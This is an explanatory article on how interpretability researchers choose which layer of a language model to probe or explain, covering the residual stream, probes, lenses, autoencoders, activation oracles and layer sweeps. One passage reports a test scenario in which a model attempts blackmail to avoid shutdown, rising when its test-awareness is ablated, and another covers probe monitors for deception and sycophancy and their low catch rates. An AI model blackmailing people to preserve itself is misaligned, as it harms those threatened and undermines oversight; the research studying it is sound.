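# Choosing which layer of a language model to probe or explain

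## What a layer is and what it means to explain one

A large language model turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), passes them through a stack of processing stages called layers or blocks, and uses the result to predict the next piece of text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the intermediate vectors represent. Most of their tools read the vectors at a single layer, which the user has to choose. The choice matters because the same word in the same sentence has a different vector at every layer, and a property that is easy to detect at one layer can be hard to detect at another.

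Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The transformer then looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. At this point "bat" has the same vector in a sentence about baseball as in one about caves. The blocks that follow add context. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

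### The residual stream

Each block has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and in a model that writes from left to right these can only be earlier tokens. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), works on each token's vector separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how the parts fit together. Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, and the running total is the *residual stream*. If h_l is a token's vector after l blocks, then

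h_(l+1) = h_l + attention + MLP

Attention takes h_l and the earlier tokens' vectors as its input, and the MLP takes h_l plus whatever attention has just added. (The formula leaves out the normalisation before each part.)

The vector at any depth of the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the blocks have added so far. Information stays there until a later block cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by writing the negative of what they read. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream. Elhage and colleagues expected vectors like this to be unusually hard to interpret.

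A researcher can copy the residual-stream vector at the input of a block, between attention and the MLP, or at the output. They can also copy what attention or the MLP contributes before the model adds it to the residual stream, which separates that block's contribution from everything that came before. People call all of these *activations*, but the word most often means the residual-stream vector at one token position and one layer, as it does here.

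### Layer numbers

Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers often give a layer's *relative depth*, its number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 24 of 36 is at 67%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports readings at 25%, 50% and 75% depth. Percentages make it easy to compare models, but they can be slightly vague about which layer is meant. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, 25% depth falls between layers 10 and 11.

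A worse problem with raw layer numbers is that two people who both report "layer 24" can mean points one block apart, even if neither has made a mistake. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a library that many researchers use to run open models, describes the list of hidden states that a model returns as the output of the embeddings followed by one entry for each layer. A 36-layer model therefore returns 37 entries. Entry 0 is the embedding, before any block has run, and entry 24 is the output of the 24th block. But code usually numbers the blocks from zero, so "block 24" is the 25th block, and entry 24 is its input.

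A single paper can use both ways of counting. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) adds a vector to a model's residual stream "after the second transformer layer", and the notes to its formula label the same place layer 1. An error of one block changes the depth by less than 3 percentage points in a 36-layer model, but by more than 8 in a 12-layer model such as GPT-2 Small. Anyone reproducing a result should check whether the layer number refers to the block's input or output, and whether the embedding counts as a layer.

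### What the tools take in and give out

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a labelled property from activations. It takes one activation and outputs a probability or a number, such as the probability that a review is positive. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer's output in image classifiers, without changing the networks themselves, and compared the errors. They likened the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

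The *logit lens* needs no labels. It multiplies an activation from an intermediate layer by the unembedding, the matrix that normally turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and ranks the tokens by score. Later versions first correct for the distance to the last layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes one of these, the J-lens, which multiplies the activation h_l by J_l, the average effect that a small change at layer l has on the final-layer vectors. The readout is softmax(W_U N(J_l h_l)), where N is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding. If J_l is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Both lenses give single tokens. In one of the paper's examples, a Llama model has to reach the concept of a black hole before it can answer "event horizon", and "black" ranks eighth in the J-lens readout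 at layer 24.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) turns an activation into a short list of active *features*, each with a strength. The features are directions in a dictionary that the SAE learns from a large sample of activations, and it is trained to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Features don't come with names, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts on which a feature is most active and guess what it stands for.

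A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) also rebuilds the activation, but through text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives one activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The activation reconstructor (AR) produces a vector from those paragraphs alone, and the researchers train the pair to bring that vector close to the original activation. The reconstructions reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8.

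An *activation oracle* takes one or more activations and a question, and answers in words. Karvonen and colleagues made one by fine-tuning a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and then the question, such as whether a review is positive. At each placeholder, they scale the activation v to the length of the oracle's own vector h and add it to h: h' = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖. The user can ask about exactly what interests them. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the oracle can use the question to help guess the answer, while an NLA does not get this cue.

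### Present, readable, used

The claim that a tool "recovers" a property from layer 20 may mean that the activation contains the information, that a simple probe can extract it, or that the model uses it. The best layer can differ across these three criteria.

Information about the prompt is almost always present in a model's vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer language model two different prompts almost surely lead to different final vectors at the last token. "Almost surely" means that the weight settings at which two prompts give the same vector form a set of measure zero, so a random initialisation avoids that set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move the weights into it. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that gave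 the same vector. The proof assumes smooth components, and quantisation (rounding values to low precision) breaks that assumption.

At face value, then, one vector identifies the whole prompt, and so determines everything anyone could work out from it. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the prompt efficiently from that one vector. Their recovery algorithm needs the vectors at every token position of a layer. It tries candidate tokens in the first position until the vector matches, then moves to the second. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the vectors at all positions. So the claim that layer 20 contains some fact about the text is weak, because it is probably true of most layers and most facts.

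Researchers usually want to know whether a reader of limited power can extract a property from an activation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) made this precise by defining information relative to what the observer can compute. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) gives a version that is easy to calculate, H(Y) − L, where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the property without the activation and L is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that predicts the property from the activation. For a yes-or-no property that holds half the time, H(Y) is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits has therefore extracted 0.8 bits, and a probe whose loss stays at 1 bit has extracted nothing, even if a stronger probe could extract something.

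The result therefore depends on the reader as well as the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLAs may be able to reach information that the model stores nonlinearly and that linear probes and SAEs miss. But readers that are language models also miss some information, so *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words. A reader can also be too strong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a "text-inversion" confound, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and then answers from that text. The answer may be right, but the researcher learns little from it about what the model had computed by that layer.

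Reading an activation cannot show whether the information in it causes the model's output. Someone has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the NLA's explanation, turned the old and new explanations back into vectors, and added the difference to the residual stream, a technique called *steering*. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, although the steering worked only about half the time.

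### Why information cannot grow with depth, except at one token

A layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output, so it cannot add information about the input. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) uses the same argument to prove that information about which features belong to which object cannot increase from one layer of a deterministic model to the next. *Conditional probing* (2021) concludes that estimating mutual information cannot be the goal of probing, since a representation of a sentence can never hold more information about a label than the sentence does.

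Yet Alain and Bengio's probes got better with depth. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 at the last block. They attribute this to deeper layers putting the information into a more convenient form. They compare a picture of a lion with the same image file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person who needs to react to the lion can only use the picture.

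In a language model, the inequality holds for the vectors at all token positions taken together. A single token's vector can gain information from one layer to the next, because attention lets it draw on the vectors at other positions. For example, the embedding of the last word in a prompt contains no information from the words before it, but after one block the vector at that position can contain information from any of them. It cannot contain information from later words at any depth, because attention in these models only runs backwards.

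Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, estimated how much information about the input token remand at each layer of small models. They sorted each layer's vectors for the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much a vector's cluster revealed about the input token. In a left-to-right language model, information about the input token fell with depth, while information about the next token rose. In a masked language model, which fills in missing words from the context on both sides, information about the input token fell and then recovered in the top two layers. A single position can recover information in this way because other positions in the sentence still have it. As Voita and colleagues note, an entire layer cannot regain information that the previous layer has lost.

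The most likely explanation for the fall in the left-to-right model is that clustering discards small differences between vectors. The estimate then measures only the information that remains after clustering, which can decrease even though, by the theorem, the last vector still identifies every token of the prompt.

### A small example: XOR

Suppose that at some early layer, one coordinate of a token's vector, a, is 1 if the sentence contains a negation and 0 otherwise. Another coordinate, b, is 1 if the statement without the negation is false and 0 otherwise. The sentence is false when exactly one of a and b is 1, so its falsehood is the XOR ("exclusive or") of a and b.

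A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c and outputs "false" if the result is above zero. Classifying the two false sentences correctly requires w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Classifying the two true ones correctly requires c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. These two sums contradict each other, so no linear probe gets more than three of the four cases right.

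Now let the MLP in the next block have a neuron that computes max(0, a + b − 1) and writes the result into an empty third coordinate, d. A linear probe with weights 1, 1 and −2 gets every case right:

| a (negated) | b (unnegated statement is false) | d | a + b − 2d | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | true |

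The step adds no information, since d can be computed from a and b. It does need a nonlinearity, because if the block only multiplied the vector by a matrix A, a probe with weights p on the new vector would give the same output as a probe with weights Aᵀp on the old one.

A researcher using linear probes would conclude that the truth of the sentence appears between these two layers. A colleague whose probe has a hidden layer would find it at both. If a later block subtracted d again to free the space, the linear probe would fail once more, even though a and b were still present. Probes on ResNet-50 improve all the way to the last layer because the network is trained to separate the same classes there that the probes predict. A language model's last layer is trained to separate next tokens, so there is no particular reason to expect truth, topic or tone to be most readable there.

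### Why researchers usually pick one layer

If properties become readable at different depths, one solution is to read every layer. This is feasible with linear probes, because each one takes little compute to train and outputs a single number, but it is less feasible with tools that write text.

An NLA reads the layer it was trained on. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the reinforcement-learning stage alone took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or about 576 GPU-hours. The model has 62 layers, so this stage would take roughly 36,000 GPU-hours for all of them (a crude figure, since the AR has fewer layers when the target layer is early). Someone also has to read the output, which is about 500 tokens per activation. A 1,000-token conversation would produce half a million tokens of explanation at one layer and 31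 million at all 62. Even at one layer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript much longer than 10,000 tokens.

Activation oracles take less compute to train, and one oracle can serve several layers. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% depth together, which took 10 H100-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. The compute needed for training is therefore hardly a reason to choose a single layer. They still used only 50% depth for their main evaluations, and a user who asks the same question at all three depths has to decide what to believe when the answers differ.

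## Deciding what the explanation should show, and at which depth it appears

When a tool gives different answers at 25%, 50% and 75% depth, the user needs to know roughly where the property in question tends to be readable, which requires naming the property first. "What is the model thinking here?" is too broad to suggest a layer, but narrower questions often suggest one. For example, a word's spelling is mostly readable from its embedding, before any block has run. A suspicion that an email is fake depends on how the email's words fit together, so it cannot be in the embedding of any one of them.

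Researchers began matching properties to depths in BERT, a masked language model that Google released in 2018. Several groups, including Tenney and colleagues, trained probes on its layers in 2019. *Where meaning lives* (2026) summarises this work as suggesting that surface features, syntax and meaning may each be easiest to find at a different depth. Tikhomirova and Wulff, who wrote the paper, think the work also encouraged people to use the last layer whenever they wanted a word's meaning, a habit that later results do not support.

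For models that generate text from left to right, researchers came to describe the early layers as turning tokens into concepts and the late layers as turning concepts back into tokens. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues credit a brief version of this idea to *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) and present their own version with four stages.

### Deleting and swapping layers

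Lad and colleagues started by damaging four GPT-2 and four Pythia models one layer at a time. The models had 12 to 48 blocks and up to 6.9 billion parameters. In one experiment, they deleted a block, so the next block received the residual stream without the deleted block's contribution. In another, they swapped two neighbouring blocks. They measured how much the output distribution changed and how often the model's top prediction stayed the same.

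The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy without retraining. Deleting or swapping middle layers had little effect, and swapping two did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or moving the first block ruined every model. Swapping the last two blocks was about as bad in some models, although GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Furman and colleagues had run a similar deletion test and found that only the first layer was crucial.

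This tolerance for a missing block is less surprising given the residual stream, which carries the output of earlier blocks past the gap. When the first block is missing, there is no earlier block's output to carry. Lad and colleagues treat that block as an extension of the embedding.

They call their first stage *detokenization*. The early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, which lets the model join fragments into words and names. For example, one attention head in layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B moves information from a word's earlier tokens to its last one.

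The next stage is *feature engineering*. Lad and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about a robbery. Probe accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. At the peak, the logit lens still spread probability over many next tokens, so the model apparently represented the word's meaning well before its prediction narrowed.

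From about the midpoint, the logit lens's predictions become steadily more certain, and Lad and colleagues call this stage *prediction ensembling*. They counted the MLP neurons whose output strongly raises the scores of particular tokens, and found that these "prediction neurons" are most common at about 85% depth. In roughly the last 10% of the depth, prediction neurons are outnumbered by neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens. This stage is *residual sharpening*, in which the model removes obsolete features and adjusts its confidence.

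The deletion experiments support only part of this account. They show that deleting the first block, and sometimes the last, does more damage than deleting a middle one, but the boundary between the second and third stages comes from the logit lens and the neuron counts. Lad and colleagues also averaged over a million tokens of text, which could hide large differences between, say, the second fragment of a long word and the last token of a question. They present the four stages as a hypothesis, and anyone choosing a layer should treat them as one.

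### Topic and similarity of whole texts

There is fairly good evidence for using the middle layers to find out what a text is about. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the output of every layer as an embedding of the text and scored it on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. The tasks involve sorting texts into categories, clustering them and ranking them by relevance. The models included the left-to-right transformers Pythia and Llama 3, as well as BERT and Mamba, a recurrent model without attention.

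In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier paper on the same question, found gains of at least 2% in three models. A gain of 2% is weak evidence, since the best of 24 layers will usually beat the last one even if the differences between them are noise. A gain of 16% is hard to explain as noise.

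Skean and colleagues explain the gain by compression. For a prompt of N tokens, they put the vectors at one layer into a matrix Z with one row per token, and compute the eigenvalues λ_i of K = ZZᵀ. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p_i, and the *prompt entropy* (in the version they mostly use) is

S = −Σ p_i log p_i

If all the tokens' vectors point in the same direction, there is only one nonzero eigenvalue and S is 0. If the vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, S is log N. In Pythia, S falls sharply in the middle layers, and it falls further in larger models. Skean and colleagues argue that these layers discard local detail and noise while keeping what matters for the task.

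This is probably not the whole explanation, because Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers also beat the last one in BERT, whose entropy stays high at all depths, and in Mamba, whose entropy changes much less than Pythia's. They also mention that the last layer may be too specialised for the training objective, which would explain the result in all of these models. Their image results give this some support. Accuracy peaked in the middle of AIM, which is trained to predict the next patch of an image, but rose all the way to the last layer in four other vision transformers trained in other ways.

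### Spelling, with and without a question

Suppose a probe at the end of the prompt "The last letter of the word 'cat' is" correctly outputs "t". The model may have stored the letter with the word, or produced it because the prompt asked for it. These possibilities point to different layers and token positions.

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) separated them in 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one linear probe at the end of a question like the one above, where the model is about to answer, and another of the same kind on the word's own tokens in a statement such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." Attention runs backwards only, so the activations at those tokens could depend only on the word and the two words before it. No word appeared in both the training and the test data. From each score, they subtracted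 what a predictor could achieve from simple facts about the word, such as its length or which letters it contains.

The word's own tokens revealed its first, last and most frequent letters in all 16 models. About 70% of this signal was already in the embedding. The share was 73% for the last letter and 82% for the most frequent letter, but only a little over half for the first letter. The intermediate layers added the rest of the first-letter signal.

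At the answer position, the signal had a bump at about 10% depth that looked similar in every model, perhaps because attention had copied the spelling from the word right next to it. The signal rose again past half depth, much more so in larger models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe for the last letter did slightly worse at the answer position than at the word itself (0.26 above the baseline, against 0.31). In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it did better at the answer position (0.43 against 0.34).

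By contrast, a linear probe at the word's own tokens could not predict word length better than the baseline, but a probe at the answer position clearly could when the prompt included three worked examples. A researcher who probed only the word's tokens would wrongly conclude that the model has no information about the word's length.

For spelling, the embedding is a good place to read what the model has stored, and the second half of the model is the place to look for the effect of a question. Acharya and colleagues do not claim to know what causes the late signal, which could be new computation, information combined from several tokens, or a change of format that happens to suit a linear probe.

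### Word meaning, and how the researcher extracts the vector

Tikhomirova and Wulff studied 58 properties of words, such as how common, concrete, or pleasant a word is. Most were based on human ratings or reaction times. For each property, they trained a linear regression at every layer of ten models, five of which read in both directions, like BERT, and five from left to right.

They extracted each word's vector from the word on its own, from the sentence "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and as an average over 50 natural sentences containing it. With the word on its own, the best layer tended to come later and the layers differed more. With context, the probes did better on every property, and large parts of the network reached 80–90% of the best score. The extraction method mattered about as much as the choice of model. A statement like "concreteness is at layer 20" therefore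 means little without the context used to extract the word's vector.

The way of scoring matters too. Tikhomirova and Wulff mainly used *selectivity*, the probe's R² minus the R² of an identical probe trained on shuffled ratings:

R²_sel = R²_obs − R²_rand

Measured by selectivity, only 7% of the best layers in the BERT-like models were in the last fifth of the network, compared with 30% by plain R². The shuffled probes always had a negative R², sometimes as low as −0.58, so a layer can gain selectivity just because its shuffled probe does worse. The two scores agree much better in the left-to-right models, where fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth by either score.

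The order of the properties was more stable than their exact depth. Tikhomirova and Wulff summarised each profile by its centre of mass, which is the average relative depth with each layer weighted by how far its selectivity exceeds that of the worst layer. This measure uses the whole curve, which is sensible when the curve is nearly flat and its peak could easily move. Frequency came earlier than emotional, social and sensory properties. With vectors averaged over 50 sentences, the rank correlation between any two models' orderings was above 0.3, and within each type of model it reached values above 0.7. A correlation of 0.3 is weak, so the ordering is a better guide within a type of model than across types.

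### The workspace band

Researchers who read activations for safety reasons usually want information that depends on the whole context, such as whether the model believes it is being tested. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where such information is readable. They read 25 evenly spaced layers of their main model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and numbered them from 0 to 100 by relative depth.

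Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens, which ranks the tokens that an activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later. In the first third of the model, the ranking was mostly noise. It then began to favour a few tokens strongly, and the same token often stayed at the top over several neighbouring positions, as expected of a topic or thought that lasts longer than a word. In the last few layers, this persistence disappeared and the top tokens increasingly matched the model's actual next token. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the geometry of the J-lens directions between layers and found an early block, a long middle block and a short late block. From these results, they placed the middle block at about 38% to 92% depth. They call it a *workspace*, after a theory that conscious thoughts are those the brain makes available to many of its processes at once.

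With 25 layers, neighbouring readings are about 4 percentage points apart, so the limits of the band cannot be located more precisely than that. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the transitions are more gradual in some models.

A more serious worry is that the J-lens may simply work badly in early layers. To check this, they ran a test that does not need it. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A. At each layer they measured where the activation h(α) lay on the line between the two pure cases:

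s = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

At the embedding, s equals α by construction. In the early layers, s was still roughly proportional to α. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them, as if the model had settled on one country. This is good evidence that something changes in the model itself at that depth. But the evidence comes from country names, and a belief about the situation might settle at a different layer.

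The band is also too wide to settle which layer to read. In one example, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while internally computing 3² − 2. With increasing depth, the J-lens gave high ranks to "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven", and in the final layers the next piece of the word the model was copying. A researcher who read only one of these layers might see the topic, the intermediate result or the answer, and miss the other two.

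The best example for beliefs about the situation is an artificial scenario in which the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Tokens such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens readout. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these tokens at the workspace layers, the model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. "Leverage" and "threatening" also appeared before the model had written anything, which hints that the readout can show plans too. But the scenario gives no reason to prefer one part of the band over another.

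The J-lens finds only part of the information in the activations. Its directions never accounted for more than 10% of the activations' variance. In one passage that called for an adjective, the model correctly predicted one as the next word, but "adjective" was missing from the readout. It appeared when the prompt asked for the part of speech instead. As with spelling, the question changed what the lens could read, so a concept's absence from the readout in the workspace band does not mean that the model lacks the information.

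Gong and colleagues used workspace bands in five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They identified each model's middle band separately before running their main tests, which is safer than copying the band limits from Claude.

### Where the stages blur

How much readability varies between layers depends on the model. Among the ten models that Tikhomirova and Wulff tested, RoBERTa-Large was about equally readable over a wide range of layers, while Qwen3-32B peaked sharply in the middle and was much less readable near both ends. These differences only partly matched the split between BERT-like and left-to-right models. Training on several languages may also matter. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes work by Zada and colleagues in which multilingual models' representations of different languages became more alike until about three-quarters of the way through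 the layers, then diverged.

Even a sharp peak in probe accuracy does not show which layer computed the property. The property may have been present for many layers in a form that a linear probe could not read, as in the XOR example. Accuracy can also rise because attention copied a finished result from another token, which Acharya and colleagues suspect explains the bump at 10% depth. Most models make nearly the same predictions with a middle block missing, so several blocks probably share much of the computation.

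The depth at which a property first becomes readable can also depend on the method used to read it. In the country experiment, the embedding already determines which country the sentence names, but the J-lens doesn't show the name until a few layers later, or until about 38% depth if the input is ambiguous. Another method might find it earlier.

The depths in the table are starting points for a layer sweep. Those given as "middle" come from curves without a single agreed peak, and a sweep from roughly 30% to 75% of the model's depth would cover most of them.

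| Property | Depth to try first | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling stored with a word | Embedding, at the word's own tokens | 16 open models, 0.6–14 billion parameters | Acharya and colleagues |
| Spelling when the prompt asks for it | Past 50%, at the answer position | The same 16 models | Acharya and colleagues |
| Syntax | Before meaning (no exact depth) | BERT and other models in earlier probing work | Lad and colleagues; Tikhomirova and Wulff |
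| How common a word is | Early, with a flat profile | Ten models, five of each type | Tikhomirova and Wulff |
| Emotional and sensory meaning of a word | Later than frequency, but before the last 20% | The same ten models | Tikhomirova and Wulff |
| Which sense of a word applies | Middle | Several families, up to 6.9 billion parameters | Lad and colleagues |
| Topic or similarity of whole texts | Middle | Pythia, Llama 3, BERT, Mamba | Skean and colleagues |
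| Meaning shared between languages | Up to about 75% | Multilingual models | *Brain-Language Model Alignment* |
| Beliefs about the situation, intermediate results, plans | 38–92% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gurnee and colleagues |
| Next token | From about 50%, clearest in the last 10% | GPT-2, Pythia and others; Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lad and colleagues; Gurnee and colleagues |

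## Sweeping the layers with a probe, or using a fixed depth

The depths in the table above come from other people's models and data, so the best layer for a new model or a slightly different property may be at a different depth. A researcher with labelled examples can find the best layer with a *layer sweep*, which means training the same probe at every layer and comparing the scores. Otherwise, the researcher can use a fixed depth, such as 60% of the way through the model, but the amount of accuracy this loses varies widely between models.

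### How to run a sweep

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, swept all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three behaviours: deception, sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim) and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. Other sweeps can follow the same steps:

1. Collect texts with and without the property that differ in as little else as possible. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio showed the model the same true fact twice, once after a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) for an honest assistant and once after one for a deceptive assistant.
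2. Decide which tokens to read, and read the same ones at every layer. They skipped the system prompt, which contains the words "honest" and "deceptive", and averaged over the tokens of the fact.
3. Run the model on each text once and save the activations from all layers.
4. Train the same type of probe at each layer with the same settings, and score it on examples that were not in its training data. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training set into five parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four. They took care not to separate the two texts of a pair.
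5. Choose a layer by a simple rule. Theirs was the earliest layer with the highest score.
6. Test the probe at that layer on data that played no part in the choice, and publish the scores of all the layers.

Saving the activations takes little space if the researcher averages over tokens first. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so 3,000 texts need about 0.8 GB for all 32 layers at two bytes per number. The high-stakes texts typically had 58 tokens to read, so saving each token's activations separately would take about 46 GB. For a linear probe, averaging first doesn't change the result, because the score of the average activation equals the average of the tokens' scores.

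It is easy to read the wrong vector by mistake. Acharya and colleagues at first read the wrong token in Gemma-2 because its tokenizer pads short texts on the left and their code assumed padding on the right. They noticed because Gemma-2-9B named a word's first letter correctly every time when it generated text freely, but scored only 0.098 in their batched test. They also point out that the last hidden state returned by Hugging Face's decoder models already includes the model's final normalisation. The last point on a sweep curve is therefore not quite comparable with the others.

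### Mass-mean probes and AUROC

For the sweep, Bajwa and Poesio used a *mass-mean probe*. It takes the average activation of the texts with the property, μ⁺, and subtracts the average activation of the texts without it, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new activation x is the dot product θ · x. The probe takes almost no compute, and when the texts come in pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two texts in a pair share. However, the probe doesn't account for how much each dimension varies within a class, so a few noisy dimensions can make it fail at a layer where logistic regression still works. Bajwa and Poesio plotted a logistic regression curve as a check but used the mass-mean curve to choose the layer.

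They compared the layers by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two deceptive texts score 3 and 1, and two honest ones score 2 and 0. The deceptive text scores higher in three of the four deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

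AUROC suits a sweep because it needs no threshold, and raw scores can have very different scales at different layers. But it can make a weak monitor look useful. On real conversations, Bajwa and Poesio's best high-stakes probe had an AUROC of 0.774. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught only about 5% of high-stakes ones.

The sweep picked layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy and layer 20 for high stakes, which are 38%, 59% and 63% of the way through the model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex behaviours become readable later. That may be true, but deception was about as readable at layer 20 as at layer 12, with an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. The choice of layer 12 came from the rule of taking the earliest layer.

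Another weakness of the choice for sycophancy is that a sweep with a last-token probe might have picked a different layer. Bajwa and Poesio averaged over tokens in all three sweeps, but the sycophantic and candid replies followed a template and differed mainly in their last words. Of the five types of probe they later tested at layer 19, the two that averaged over tokens did worst.

### Why the best layer's score is too high

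If a probe classifies 80% of 400 test examples correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02. Suppose a model has 36 layers, all with a true accuracy of 0.80, and the errors in the 36 estimates are independent. The highest of 36 normally distributed estimates is on average 2.1 standard errors above the mean, so the best layer would appear to have an accuracy of about 0.84, although it is no better than the others.

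The errors are not really independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and the researcher tests every layer on the same examples. If any two layers' errors have correlation ρ and standard error σ, then

expected excess ≈ 2.1 · σ · √(1 − ρ)

The shared part of the error raises or lowers all the layers' scores together, so only the unshared part can make one layer score higher than the others by luck. With ρ = 0.9, the excess falls from 0.04 to 0.013. It also falls if a few layers really are better than the others, because fewer layers then have a chance of scoring highest.

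Acharya and colleagues measured the excess in their study of spelling, probing 12 layers per model on about 800 examples per task. They divided the examples into three parts and, for each part, chose the layer that did best on the other two. The highest score on the whole curve exceeded the score from this procedure by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. For comparison, 12 equally good layers with independent errors would give an excess of about 0.023 at 80% accuracy. The measured excess may be slightly too low, because the probes that helped choose the layer for one part had trained on some of that part's examples.

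An excess of 0.02 hardly matters if the best layer scores 0.95 and the last one 0.60, but it matters a lot for a claimed gain of 2%, like some of those in the previous section. Choosing the layer on one set of data and reporting its score on another, as Bajwa and Poesio did, solves the problem. The bias affects the reported score more than the usefulness of the choice, since picking any one of several equally good layers does no harm.

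### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A probe can also score well because it has memorised its training examples. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed *control tasks*, which give each word a random label and keep that label wherever the word appears. The language model cannot already represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated selectivity with shuffled ratings instead. In a sweep, researchers have to repeat the control task at every layer, because memorising words may be easier at some layers.

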